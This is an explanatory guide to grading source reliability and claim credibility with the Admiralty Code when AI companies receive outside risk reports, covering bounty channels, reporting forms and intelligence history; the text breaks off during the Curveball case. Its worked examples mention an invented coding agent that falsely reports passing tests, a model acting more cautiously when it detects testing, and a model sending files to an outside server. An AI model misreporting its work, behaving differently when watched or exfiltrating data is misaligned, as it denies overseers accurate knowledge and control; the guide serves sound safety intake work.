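# Grading source reliability and claim credibility in external AI risk reports

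## Reports from outside and the two-part grade

An external report is any claim about a risk from a company's AI systems or conduct that reaches the company's safety team from outside. The sender may be a security researcher, a customer, a former employee or a journalist, and the team often knows nothing about them. Intake covers the steps from the report's arrival to the decision on what to do about it.

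Much of intake consists of judging how far the team can trust the source and how likely each claim is to be true. Intelligence services have made these two judgements separately since the Second World War. They write the result as a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility, such as B2. Analysts call the scheme the NATO system or the Admiralty Code, after the British government department that ran the Royal Navy.

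### Kinds of external report

Some reports arrive through channels that companies built for them. Anthropic and OpenAI take submissions through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, firms that run bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Google has its own Vulnerability Reporting Program. A typical bounty submission contains a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions it should refuse to give, and the steps to reproduce the result. Other flaw reports involve no reward. For example, an accountant might write to a company because its model keeps stating tax rules that don't exist.

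*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems and found that they differ widely in what they accept. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack (input written to make a model misbehave), but its programme accepts only three of them. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports: those run by Anthropic, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University body that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities. Even experienced researchers struggle to find the right channel, and many people instead post jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on social media.

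A different sort of report comes from evaluators, organisations that test models, sometimes with special access from the developer. An evaluator might write that a model behaves more cautiously whenever the prompt makes it obvious that it is being tested. Evaluators usually give their name and describe their method, so the team has some basis for grading both the source and the claim.

Insiders' tips count as external when they come in by an outside route. For example, a former contractor might write from a private address to say that managers cut a safety test short before a release. Insiders may know things that no outside tester could find. Their motives vary, and a tip sent out of vengeance can still be true. *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015) lists public duty, remorse, greed, fear, loyalty and vengeance among the motives of informants who deal with police and intelligence analysts.

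Press stories that cite unnamed staff add another person, the reporter, between the team and the facts. If a newspaper writes that three employees doubted the safety of a new model, the team can look up the track records of the paper and the reporter, but not those of the employees. Incident databases, which are public collections of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, have a similar problem. An entry might describe a chatbot that gave a user dangerous dietary advice and link to two news articles. The database's editors did not witness the event, and often the journalists did not either.

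Longpre and colleagues define four terms that reporters and safety teams use. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or unwanted effects. An *incident* is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A *vulnerability* has the same definition as a hazard, but security professionals mostly use this word where safety engineers say "hazard". "Flaw" is the broadest term because a flaw requires neither malicious intent nor any harm so far.

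These words matter for grading because they call for different evidence. An incident has a date and a place and usually leaves logs or witnesses. A hazard report is partly a claim about the future. Some external reports, such as an allegation that a company's managers knew of a problem and kept quiet, don't fit neatly into any of the four definitions.

### Who says so, and is it true?

Readers tend to judge a surprising message by who sent it, which can lead them to accept false claims and dismiss true ones. A researcher with ten valid findings can still misread a log, and a stranger with no record can attach a recording that anyone can check. Murstad and O'Connor warn against accepting or dismissing a claim because of its source in *Enhance Your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System*, a guide for computer security teams. *Reliability and Confidence*, part of the documentation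 for OpenCTI, a platform on which such teams store and share information about threats, also separates the source from the claim. Reliability describes the source and often reflects the whole history of dealings with an organisation, while credibility describes the information and depends on what else people know about the subject.

A single blended grade would also make it harder to tell what to do next. A report marked "medium" could be a very odd claim from a trusted evaluator, in which case the obvious step is to ask the evaluator how they know. It could equally be a claim from a habitual exaggerator that fits all the other evidence, in which case further questions about the sender would add little.

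Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an online guide for analysts, goes too far in saying that a source's record reveals nothing about whether today's report is accurate. If a source has been right nine times out of ten, that is a reason to expect its next report to be right. The better argument for keeping the two grades separate is that it avoids double counting. A grader who gives a source a B, and then raises the claim's grade to a 2 because of that B, gives the reader two favourable marks based on one piece of evidence. If the grades are kept separate, the record counts only once, when someone later combines the two grades into an overall view.

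Hanson points out that disbelieving everything is no more useful than believing everything when there are decisions to make. A safety team that ignored all unnamed senders would avoid chasing their false alarms but would also miss all their true warnings.

### From the Admiralty to NATO

The code came from the Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division. Ewen Montagu, who served there during the war, credited it to John Godfrey, the division's director. Pangea Research dates it to 1939, relying on Donald McLachlan's history *Room 39* (1968), and says the director needed a way to mark the quality of the many reports arriving from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long written caveat to each one. Murstad and O'Connor place the origin more loosely in the early twentieth century, but the attribution to Godfrey points to the years around the outbreak of war.

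Other services adopted the code, including the US Army by 1951. NATO included it in STANAG 2511, a standardisation agreement that commits member states to a common procedure. The 2003 edition described the grades at some length. The scales later moved into NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1), whose table gives only a short label for each grade. AJP-2.1 places grading in a step called evaluation, after incoming information is sorted and filed but before it is analysed. The person who grades a report is therefore often not the person who relies on the grade.

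Police investigators also use the code, and it has spread to computer security, where analysts do work similar to that of an AI safety team. They must judge claims from strangers on criminal forums, such as a boast that someone has broken into a bank. Besides OpenCTI, the open-source platform MISP includes the Admiralty scale among its standard tags.

### The two scales

The labels below are from NATO's AJP-2.1. The criteria follow the US Army's field manual on human intelligence, FM 2-22.3, which gives details that NATO's brief table leaves to the grader's judgment.

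| Grade | Label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Source reliability** | | |
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; a history of mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts, but the source has provided valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts, but the source has provided valid information in the past |
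| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information to evaluate the source |
| **Information credibility** | | |
| 1 | Completely credible (older label: confirmed by other sources) | Independent sources confirm it; logical in itself; consistent with other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; logical in itself; consistent with other information on the subject |
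| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information on the subject |
| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; not logical in itself; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

The older label for grade 1, "confirmed", is more useful than "completely credible" because it names the requirement that at least one other independent source support the claim. A claim that merely sounds right could be called "completely credible". Independent confirmation is also the only difference between a 1 and a 2, since both grades have the same criteria for logic and consistency.

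The letter grade depends mostly on the source's record. STANAG 2511 described an A source as "tried and trusted" and an E source as one that had proved unworthy of any confidence. A grader can apply either description only if somebody has dealt with the source before. C and D both describe a source that has provided some valid information in the past. They differ only in how much doubt the grader feels, so two careful graders could easily disagree over which applies.

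The number scale has a bias that matters for warnings about new technology, because grades 2 and 3 depend on a claim agreeing with what the team already believes. Under STANAG 2511, a claim got a 5 if it contradicted earlier reporting or conflicted markedly with the established pattern of the thing under observation. The first correct report of a new kind of failure may do that. A 5 therefore records a conflict with present knowledge, which is sometimes wrong.

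### Reading a grade

NATO's own example of a grade is B2, where the letter B means the source is usually reliable and the 2 means the grader judges the information probably true. In AI safety work, this might be a bounty hunter with a mostly good record who reports a weakness that fits what the team knows about the model but that nobody else has confirmed. Even specialists can be inconsistent about confirmation. Murstad and O'Connor correctly define a 2 as unconfirmed, but elsewhere they say a B2 should mean "other folks are backing it up". Under the official criteria, independent backing would make it a B1.

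A completely reliable source can make an improbable claim, which is graded A5. Suppose an evaluator whose past findings have all held up reports that a model sent files to an outside server, but network records show that the test machine had no connection. The report gets an A for the evaluator's history and a 5 because it conflicts with the records. Either the evaluator has made a rare mistake or the records are incomplete, and the grade alone is not enough to tell which.

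E1 is the reverse, a confirmed claim from an unreliable source. A sender with a string of false alarms might report a jailbreak that two unrelated research groups have already reproduced. The sender's history then matters little in judging whether the jailbreak works, but it still matters in judging the sender's next message, and one correct report gives the team no reason to raise the E.

F6 means that the grader can judge neither the source nor the claim. For example, an anonymous first-time sender might describe behaviour in a system that nobody on the team has examined. Pangea Research calls F6 the most common grade in open-source intelligence, which relies on publicly available material. It is likely to be common at AI companies too, because many people use their systems and few of them send more than one report.

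### What F and 6 mean

The letters A to E rank sources from best to worst, and the numbers 1 to 5 do the same for claims. F and 6 are outside that ranking and mean that the grader does not know enough to judge the source or the claim. A team has more reason to listen to a new source, graded F, than to a proven liar, graded E.

F is easy to misread as the lowest grade for a source, because it comes after E in the alphabet and means "fail" in many schools. Murstad and O'Connor suggest that a security team could set its systems to automatically escalate anything graded B2 or higher. That rule would rank F below B, so it would pass over every unknown sender, whatever the claim. A team needs another way to handle the 11 of 36 possible letter-number pairs that contain an F or a 6.

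Murstad and O'Connor also use 6 for claims that nobody has looked at yet, which goes beyond the official meaning. A team that follows this practice cannot tell from the grade whether it tried and failed to judge a claim or has not yet looked at it. Leaving the grade blank until someone has assessed the claim avoids this confusion.

Choosing between a 4 and a 6 also takes care, because both can apply when there is no other information on the subject. A 4 also requires the claim to be "not logical", which means that something about it makes poor sense on its own terms. Pangea Research gives the example of a police tip about crime in an area where the analyst has no other coverage, and grades it 4 because there is nothing to check it against. A 6 seems closer to the criteria, unless the tip itself is hard to believe. The difference matters for AI companies because many reports concern behaviour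 that no one has measured, and a 4 counts against such a report merely for being new.

F is also a coarse category. Pangea Research observes that a long-established account with a verified identity and an anonymous account opened that morning both get an F if neither has a record with the grader. Most analysts would not trust the two equally. The letter can't show that difference, so any detail about an unknown sender has to go into the written record beside the grade.

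### Grading the two parts independently

NATO tells graders to consider reliability and credibility independently, so that neither grade influences the other. The credibility number should therefore be the same whoever sent the report. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that graders find this instruction hard to follow. NATO also acknowledges in its doctrine that a rating depends partly on the grader's subjective judgement.

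NATO adds that the analyst should consider the source's access to the information, which depends on the particular claim. A truthful, competent engineer with years of accurate reports may have no way of knowing what the board discussed last week. Neither scale has a grade for access, so nothing in the code prompts a grader to consider it. Murstad and O'Connor similarly warn that an A on one topic does not carry over to another.

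The code omits other information that a safety team needs. Pangea Research notes that it does not record the source's motive, the age of the information or limits on who may see it. It also does not record severity, so a B2 may concern a spelling error or a route to a biological weapon. No official rule combines the two grades into a single rank. A B2 is plainly better than a C3, but the doctrine does not settle whether an A4 deserves more belief than a D1.

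### An invented report

An invented case can show how the steps of intake work in practice. The company, the product and the sender below do not exist. An unnamed person writes to an AI company's safety team and makes three claims:

- (a) The company's coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software with little supervision, falsely reports that tests passed in 30% of long sessions in one programming language.
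- (b) An employee said that the company knew.
- (c) This will cause serious harm in hospitals.

The claims differ in almost every respect that matters for grading, though the message reads as one accusation. Claim (a) describes a flaw and gives a rate of 30%. A software test is a small program that checks whether other code works, so a false report of success can lead a developer to release broken code. The sender has not said how long a "long" session is or how many sessions the 30% comes from, but the company can run its own agent and count the false reports.

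Claim (b) concerns the company's conduct, and it is second-hand. The sender may be honestly repeating what the employee said, but the employee may have been guessing or passing on gossip. The question of access therefore covers both whether the sender spoke to an employee and whether that employee was in a position to know. "The company knew" is also vague. It could mean that one engineer had filed a bug report or that senior managers had discussed the problem and decided to do nothing.

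Claim (c) is a forecast, and in Longpre and colleagues' terms it alleges a hazard. For it to come true, (a) must be at least roughly true, hospitals must run software written with this agent in this language, a serious error must get past every later check, and that error must affect patients. The claim can be reasonable before any of this happens, and proving (a) would not be enough to establish it.

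The sender is anonymous and has no track record, so their letter grade can only be F for now. Each of the three claims needs its own number. If the whole message got a single number, the alarm over hospitals could influence how the team judges the test results, or the hearsay in (b) could lower the rating of a measurement that the company can repeat on its own machines.

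## Recording a report and grading its source

Before anyone grades the message about the coding agent, someone on the safety team has to record what the sender claimed and left out, starting with the exact wording. When colleagues summarise the message for each other, "the company knew" can easily become "management hid the problem", and the team would then be grading a claim the sender didn't make.

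### What to record

The record needs the model's name and version, because a fault in one version may be absent from the next. It also needs the access route, because settings and instructions can differ between routes, so a failure on one may not appear on another. For example, people can use Anthropic's model Claude on a website, through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need all of these details plus the location, which can determine which laws apply. Most of the forms in that study have a field for the model's name but either leave the other details to an open text box or omit them.

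Transcripts should be complete, since a screenshot of a model's last answer leaves out the earlier messages that may have caused it. A session identifier is even better, because it lets the company find the conversation in its own logs instead of relying on the sender's copy.

The team needs the number of attempts as well as the number of failures to assess a claim about frequency. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. The 30% in the invented report could mean three sessions out of ten or 300 out of a thousand. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65% in the first case and from about 27% to 33% in the second.

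The record should also state how the sender knows each thing they report, whether they saw it, measured it, read it, heard it from someone or worked it out. Senders often leave this out because it seems obvious to them, but it's the detail the team will need most when grading the source.

Finally, the team should ask who else the sender has told. If the sender has already gone to the press or plans to publish next week, the team has less time. The answer also helps the team work out whether a later report came from the same person. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that information about public disclosure is critical for setting priorities, but only two of the forms in the study, Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's, collect it.

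### Easy forms and useful forms

A long list of questions discourages people from reporting. To examine this problem, Longpre and colleagues compared the twelve reporting systems field by field and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Reporters wanted short, simple forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team.

The existing forms settle this conflict very differently. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, four of them compulsory. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, has up to 30, six of them compulsory. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether the report involves child sexual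 abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form ends there and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be illegal.

This is a sensible design, but the evidence for it is still thin. Nobody has yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up their handling. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found, and they pointed out ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option. That option matters because a sender who must fill in a model version will often guess, and the guess then looks like a fact in the record.

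A team can also start with a short form and ask for the rest later, if it can reach the sender. That is difficult when the sender wants to stay anonymous, which only three of the twelve systems allow. Longpre and Appel argue that a reporting system should let people submit anonymously and still talk to the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate.

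### How the companies take reports

Anthropic lists four routes for outsiders to report problems: a form for security vulnerabilities under its disclosure policy, bounty programmes on HackerOne, an email address for users with safety concerns or jailbreaks, and contact with the research community. A version of Anthropic's policy on HackerOne gives a different email address for safety concerns and asks for enough detail to replicate the issue. Two people who find the same jailbreak might therefore write to different inboxes. Unless both reports go into one register, the people reading each inbox won't know about the other report.

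Under its bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell the public or any third party about a vulnerability until the company confirms in writing that they may. The request is reasonable, but it gives a researcher who has already told a friend a reason to hide that. A team that wants an honest answer to "who else knows?" should promise that the answer won't cost the sender their reward.

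OpenAI has run a security bounty on Bugcrowd since April 2023 and had paid out for 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, and agents that take forbidden actions on a large scale. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI has a separate form for ordinary users to report content. Google's form for AI vulnerabilities has ten to twelve fields, and Google uses other channels for complaints about what a model said.

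The invented message would fit these channels badly. Claim (a) is about a tool that gives wrong results, with no attacker or forbidden content involved. Claim (b) is an allegation about the company's conduct, which none of these forms was built to handle. Claim (c) concerns harm that has not happened. The sender would probably write to a general email address instead, where no form would prompt them for the missing details.

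None of the three companies appears to publish a two-part grade for incoming reports. Longpre and colleagues compared forms on nearly thirty kinds of information, including severity, prevalence and the reporter's connection to the system, but not source reliability or information credibility. Companies may grade senders privately. *Admiralty Scale*, the documentation for the tags used in the MISP platform, provides separate machine-readable tags for the letter and the number, so a company could add both to its existing ticket system as two ordinary fields.

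### Splitting the message and tracing each claim

Two statements belong in separate claims if one could be true while the other is false. The invented message contains at least three such claims, two of which could be split further. The agent might misreport its tests, but in 3% of long sessions instead of 30%. An employee might have said that the company knew but been wrong. Three entries are enough for a first record if the notes mention these possibilities.

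The next step is to trace each claim back from the safety team's inbox to the event. *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker's essay on how intelligence services learn from testimony, recommends drawing this path and estimating how well each link preserves the information. If a message has passed through several people, the estimates are multiplied. For example, if a source passes on what they hear with a reliability of 0.9, but heard the claim from someone with a reliability of 0.5, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

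The exact figure deserves little trust, because a safety team would rarely have good numbers to put in, and because 0.45 describes the chain and is not the probability that the claim is true. A garbled rumour can happen to be correct. The multiplication does show why a trustworthy sender cannot repair a weak link further back. For the invented report, the chains look like this:

| Claim | Path from the event to the team | What the team does not know |
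|---|---|---|
| (a) False test results in 30% of long sessions | Agent's sessions → logs → a count, perhaps by an AI tool → sender | Who ran the sessions, how many there were, and who or what counted the failures |
| (b) The company knew | A document, meeting or rumour → employee → sender | The employee's role, their exact words, and whether they read, heard or guessed it |
| (c) Serious harm in hospitals | Claim (a) and assumptions about hospitals → sender's reasoning | Whether the sender knows of any hospital that relies on software written with the agent |

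Each link is a separate source. If the sender pasted two hundred logs into a chatbot and asked how often the agent had misreported its tests, the 30% figure would come from the chatbot, which may have miscounted even if the sender is honest. Documents are sources too. An engineer's bug report that describes a failure is better evidence of what the company knew than a slide that lists "test reliability" among twenty possible risks.

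### Five questions about a source

The US Army's criteria for the letter grade mention authenticity, competence, trustworthiness and past record. For an AI company, it helps to split trustworthiness into more specific questions and to add access as a criterion. NATO tells analysts to consider access, but neither scale includes it.

Authenticity means that the source is who or what it appears to be. A team can check whether a message apparently from a university researcher came from the university's mail system, or whether a session identifier exists in the company's logs. If the sender is anonymous, the team can't verify their identity but can still check their material, because whether a session log is genuine doesn't depend on who sent it.

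Competence is the ability to understand what one has seen. Someone who reports that a coding agent lied about its tests needs to know that a test can also pass because it was badly written, in which case the agent's statement was true. The competence a source needs depends on what they pass on. Tucker points out that people can transmit information accurately without understanding it. A customer needs almost no expertise to forward a complete log, but a good deal to offer a diagnosis.

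Access, or whether the source was in a position to know, depends on the claim. For claim (b), the employee's job matters more than the sender's honesty. Someone who helped test the agent could have read the relevant bug reports, whereas someone in sales might only have heard colleagues complain.

Motive covers what the source stands to gain. A bounty hunter earns money from a finding, a competitor gains if a rival's product looks dangerous, and a dismissed contractor may want revenge. It helps to ask which claims the motive could distort, and in which direction. A bounty hunter has a reason to exaggerate a jailbreak's severity, but little reason to invent a jailbreak that the company will test within the hour.

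The last question is about the source's record on this subject. STANAG 2511, the older NATO agreement, tied the letter to how often a source's past reports had been true. Tucker cautions that most sources have made too few checkable claims for a meaningful percentage, and that a record can be faked. An adversary can supply a long series of true but trivial reports and then add one damaging falsehood. Ten correct reports about rude chatbot answers are therefore weak support for an eleventh about stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

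### Are the criteria too vague?

In chapter 7 of a NATO research report, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, argue that the official criteria leave terms such as competence and trustworthiness vague and do not say how much weight each should have. Tucker cites a 2019 article in which they similarly object that readers can interpret "usually reliable" in many ways, and that the NATO standard does not distinguish a source who saw something from one who heard about it. They add that a source's reliability can vary greatly with the kind of information and the circumstances in which it was collected.

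The criticism is right. Suppose a skilled engineer who left the company on bad terms sends in a claim about a system she used to maintain. She has sent two reports before, one correct and one wrong. A grader who cares most about competence and access might give her a B, while one who cares most about motive might give her a D. Both could cite the doctrine to defend the grade, and a reader who saw only the letter could not tell which reasoning produced it.

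Fixed weights would make grades more consistent, but they could easily produce the same errors every time. Tucker discusses a proposal by Pichon and colleagues to score Twitter accounts as intelligence sources using measures such as follower numbers, posting frequency and grammatical mistakes. Under those rules, an articulate and popular conspiracy theorist would score well. Such rules also tend to have exceptions and to contradict one another. Relying only on experience is no better, since analysts' judgements have also proved fallible in experiments.

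The five criteria are still worth keeping as prompts. A grader who has to write a sentence on each is less likely to forget to consider the source's access, and a colleague who disagrees with the letter grade can see which answer they dispute. The grade should rest mainly on the source's record, because that is the easiest of the five to check, with the other answers written beside it. The next reader learns far more from a note such as "C; worked on this system until March; dismissed; one of two earlier reports held up" than from the C alone.

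### Warnings of Chinese intervention in Korea

Motive is the criterion most likely to outweigh the others, and the autumn of 1950 is often cited as an example. United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, describes two reports the Americans had received by mid-October. A former Chinese Nationalist officer, whom the CIA had sent into Manchuria to contact old colleagues now serving in the Communist army, reported more than 300,000 troops near the border. On 15 October a CIA-led force of South Korean irregulars reported that Chinese troops were moving into Korea. Both reports were accurate, but that same day MacArthur told President Truman that there was little chance of a large-scale Chinese intervention.

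A common explanation is that American officials dismissed such warnings as self-serving. The Nationalists had lost the Chinese civil war a year earlier and stood to gain if the United States fought the victors. Truman's memoirs give a clearer example from the opposite political side. India's ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, had passed on China's warning that it would intervene. Truman wrote that Panikkar had often played the Chinese Communists' game and was not an impartial observer.

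The suspicion was reasonable in both cases, but each source's sympathies also gave him access. The Nationalist officer could reach Communist soldiers because he had once served with them. Panikkar's closeness to the Chinese government made him more likely to repeat its message correctly, though whether the government meant what it said was a separate question. The officer's figure could also be compared with a late August estimate by MacArthur's own intelligence staff, which put the number of regular Chinese troops in Manchuria at 246,000.

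Motive explains only part of the failure. Cohen (1988), in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, cautions that it was more complicated than popular accounts suggest. Rose mainly blames a fixed belief in Washington that Moscow made the decisions for all Communist states and did not want a general war. On 12 October the CIA concluded that full-scale Chinese intervention was not probable that year unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. Officials also discounted intercepted Chinese communications showing large troop movements, even though nobody had written them to please or deceive American readers. Better grading of the human sources might have helped, but it would not have corrected the belief about Moscow.

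A safety team should record a suspicious motive and then assess the claim. If a competitor's engineer submits a jailbreak with the full prompt, the team can test it by running the prompt. Motive deserves more weight when the team has only the source's word, as with the employee's remark in claim (b).

### Sources that are hard to grade

An anonymous sender normally gets an F, but a recipient may still be able to build up a record of that sender's reports. FLARE-AI is designed to replace a reporter's identity with a one-way hash, a string of characters computed from the identity that cannot easily be turned back into it. If the same input always produces the same string, a recipient could recognise a returning sender without learning their name. However, someone with a list of likely email addresses could try to identify the sender by computing the string for each address and looking for a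 match.

A pseudonym with a history is easier to grade. HackerOne, for instance, scores researchers on how their earlier reports turned out, and a handle with forty valid findings may deserve a B even if nobody knows their real name. The grade applies to the account, so the team should consider whether the same person still controls it, especially after a sudden change of subject or style or a jump from small findings to a spectacular one.

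The two official texts can lead to different grades for first-time reporters who give their names. STANAG 2511 used F for a source that had not been used before. The US Army's wording, reproduced in the encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, defines F as insufficient information to evaluate reliability and adds that such a source "may or may not be reliable". A professor with twenty years of sound published work on software testing gets an F under STANAG 2511 when she first writes to the company, but the Army's definition allows the team to look at her published record and give her a B for claims about testing. The Army's version is better for intake because it lets the team use what it can find out about a new source.

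When a report is written with AI, the team should establish whether a person or an AI tool produced the finding. If a person found the flaw and used a chatbot only to tidy up the English, the team should grade the person as usual. If an AI tool searched for flaws by itself and its owner forwarded the output unread, the tool is the source, and the record should include its name and version. The team can give a tool a letter grade based on the share of its findings that hold up, but a new version has to earn its own grade. Good prose used to be a modest sign of competence, but it no longer is. Logs and references can also be invented, so session identifiers that the company can look up are better evidence than pages of explanation.

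Anthropic also sends reports to others, because it builds AI tools that find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Under its operating principles for disclosing these vulnerabilities, it aims to send reports that a human has reviewed, include suggested fixes where possible, and submit reports no faster than the software's maintainers can handle them. A safety team could reasonably ask the people who send it reports whether a person has checked and reproduced the finding.

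News stories that cite unnamed staff need two letters, one for the outlet and one for the staff. Suppose a newspaper reports that many employees of an AI company no longer believe its strongest internal model can be released safely, and that the model has been hard to control in tests. A team that has found the newspaper accurate might give it a B. Any reader who does not know who the employees are would grade them F, although the reporters presumably do know and may have checked what jobs they hold. Recording "outlet B, staff F" is more informative than choosing one letter for both.

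Such a story would also contain claims that need different kinds of access. Employees are the best witnesses to their own doubts, but only some of them would have seen for themselves whether the model resisted control in tests. "Many" employees could mean a dozen or several hundred. The company's safety team could find out how widespread the doubts are with an anonymous staff survey, without exposing anyone who had spoken to a reporter.

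### When F is the right grade

F is the right grade when the team has looked for a source's record and found nothing that bears on the claim. A busy grader may skip that search and mark every unfamiliar name F, wrongly including a researcher who has already sent three reports to another department.

Graders can also use an F to politely avoid giving a D or an E. Suppose a well-known commentator has sent four alarming reports in a year and all four proved false when checked. Giving that person an F spares the team an awkward conversation, but it hides from the next grader how much the team knows about the source's reliability. Graders may also be tempted to give a stranger a C because an F looks insulting. A C would be inaccurate because it means that the source has provided valid information before, and a stranger has no such history.

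In most of these cases, it is enough for whoever assigns an F to write down where they looked and what would change the grade. An F with no note could mean that nobody tried to assess the source, whereas "F; no earlier reports under this address; sender has not said who they are" shows what the grader found. Estimating how often reports from unknown senders turn out to be true is a separate task that requires counting past cases.

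### How British police grade sources

Police in England and Wales use a related scheme, known as 3x5x2, which the College of Policing describes in its guidance on intelligence reports. It has only three grades for the source: 1 for reliable, 2 for untested and 3 for not reliable. The five grades for the information are letters, so the order is the reverse of the Admiralty Code's:

- A: known directly to the source
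- B: known indirectly to the source but corroborated
- C: known indirectly to the source
- D: not known
- E: suspected to be false

A final letter, P or C, shows whether others may share the report freely within the law or only under conditions.

The police scheme has two advantages for a safety team. "Untested" is harder to misread than F because it is in plain English and sits in the middle of the scale. Separating direct from indirect knowledge also prompts the grader to ask what access the source had. But the information grade is a weaker guide to whether the claim is likely to be true. A source can misremember or lie about something they saw directly, and the claim would still get an A because the grade describes how they claim to know it. With only three source grades, a grader also cannot distinguish a researcher who is nearly always right from one who is right slightly more often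 than not.

Mixing the two schemes would be a mistake, particularly for a team that hires former police analysts. The letter E meant an untested source in the older police scheme, 5x5x5, but it means an unreliable source in the Admiralty Code. A team is better off keeping the Admiralty letters and adding a field that records whether the source's knowledge is direct or indirect.

For the invented report, that field would be blank for claim (a) until the sender says who ran the sessions, "indirect" for claim (b) and "inference" for claim (c). The sender has an F for all three claims, and the employee has a separate F for claim (b). The team can now write back with specific questions. How many sessions were there, and who or what counted the failures? Can the sender supply session identifiers? What were the employee's exact words? Had the employee read about the problem, seen it or heard about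 it from someone else? Does the sender know of a hospital that uses software written with the agent? The team should not ask for the employee's name, because a name could expose that person to retaliation and the answers about access would be useful without it.

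## Grading the claim: corroboration and reproduction

While the safety team waits for the sender's answers, it can give each claim a provisional credibility number. The official criteria base this number on whether the claim is logical, agrees with other information and is confirmed by independent sources. Specific detail also tends to impress graders, although neither NATO's table nor the US Army's criteria include it.

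### Fit, consistency and detail

To check whether a claim fits the known facts, the grader lists those that support it and those that conflict with it. Without a list, a claim can seem well supported just because the grader expected it. Suppose someone reports that the agent repeated a password from another customer's session. If the agent is designed to store nothing between sessions, the claim conflicts with that design, and the grader should ask how sure the team is that the design works as intended.

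Checking internal consistency requires much less outside knowledge. In October 2002 a journalist gave a US embassy documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. International nuclear inspectors spotted this and other errors as soon as they received copies, months after the embassy did. Simple arithmetic can expose similar problems in an AI report. If the sender of the invented message says the 30% came from 25 sessions, that would mean 7.5 failures, so the figure is either rounded or wrong.

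Detail is useful mainly because the team can check it. Unchecked detail is weak evidence, since anyone who knows the subject well can invent it.

The grader can then choose the number whose official criteria fit best. No number exactly fits a logical claim that good evidence contradicts. A 5 is the closest, with a note describing the conflict.

### Counting origins

The first true report of a new kind of failure can't be graded 1 when it arrives, however good it is, because there is no other report to match it. A false claim can look confirmed if several sources repeat the same error, which analysts call circular reporting. In April 2003 the CIA recalled three reports about the Niger uranium deal after concluding that the reporting rested on the forged documents. The three reports should have counted as one piece of evidence.

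The grader traces each item that seems to support the claim back to its first observation and records who observed what, when and by what method. If several items rest on the same observation, the grader counts them once.

Suppose that a week after the invented message arrives, a blogger writes that the coding agent fakes its test results in 30% of long sessions. A forum thread discusses the post, and an incident database adds an entry that links to both. The team now has four documents, but if the blogger got the figure from the sender, they all go back to one count of one set of sessions. The message and the blog post give the same figure, which is a reason to suspect this.

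A second person's observation can be independent even if the first report prompted it. If a programmer reads the blog post, runs fifty sessions of her own and finds false test results, her sessions are a new origin. The team should still ask how many other people tried and found no false results, because people who find nothing are less likely to write about it.

Separate observations can also share a faulty method. Two unconnected customers might ask the same chatbot to count failures in their logs, and the chatbot might make the same mistake for both. An item that the grader can't trace at all, as with most unnamed sources in the press, shouldn't count as a separate origin. Tracing is also less reliable when someone plants several reports that appear unrelated.

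### Curveball

The case of an Iraqi chemical engineer whom US intelligence called Curveball shows how much can go wrong when nobody checks how many original sources are behind a set of reports. In early 2000, US agencies began to receive his claims that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his claims to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). By September 2001, the DIA had sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, Secretary of State Colin Powell relied principally on information that came indirectly from Curveball when he told the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons.

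The foreign service refused to give the Americans direct access. It said that Curveball would not speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. One US official met him in May 2000 to look for physical signs that he had been present at a biological accident he described. The examination was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

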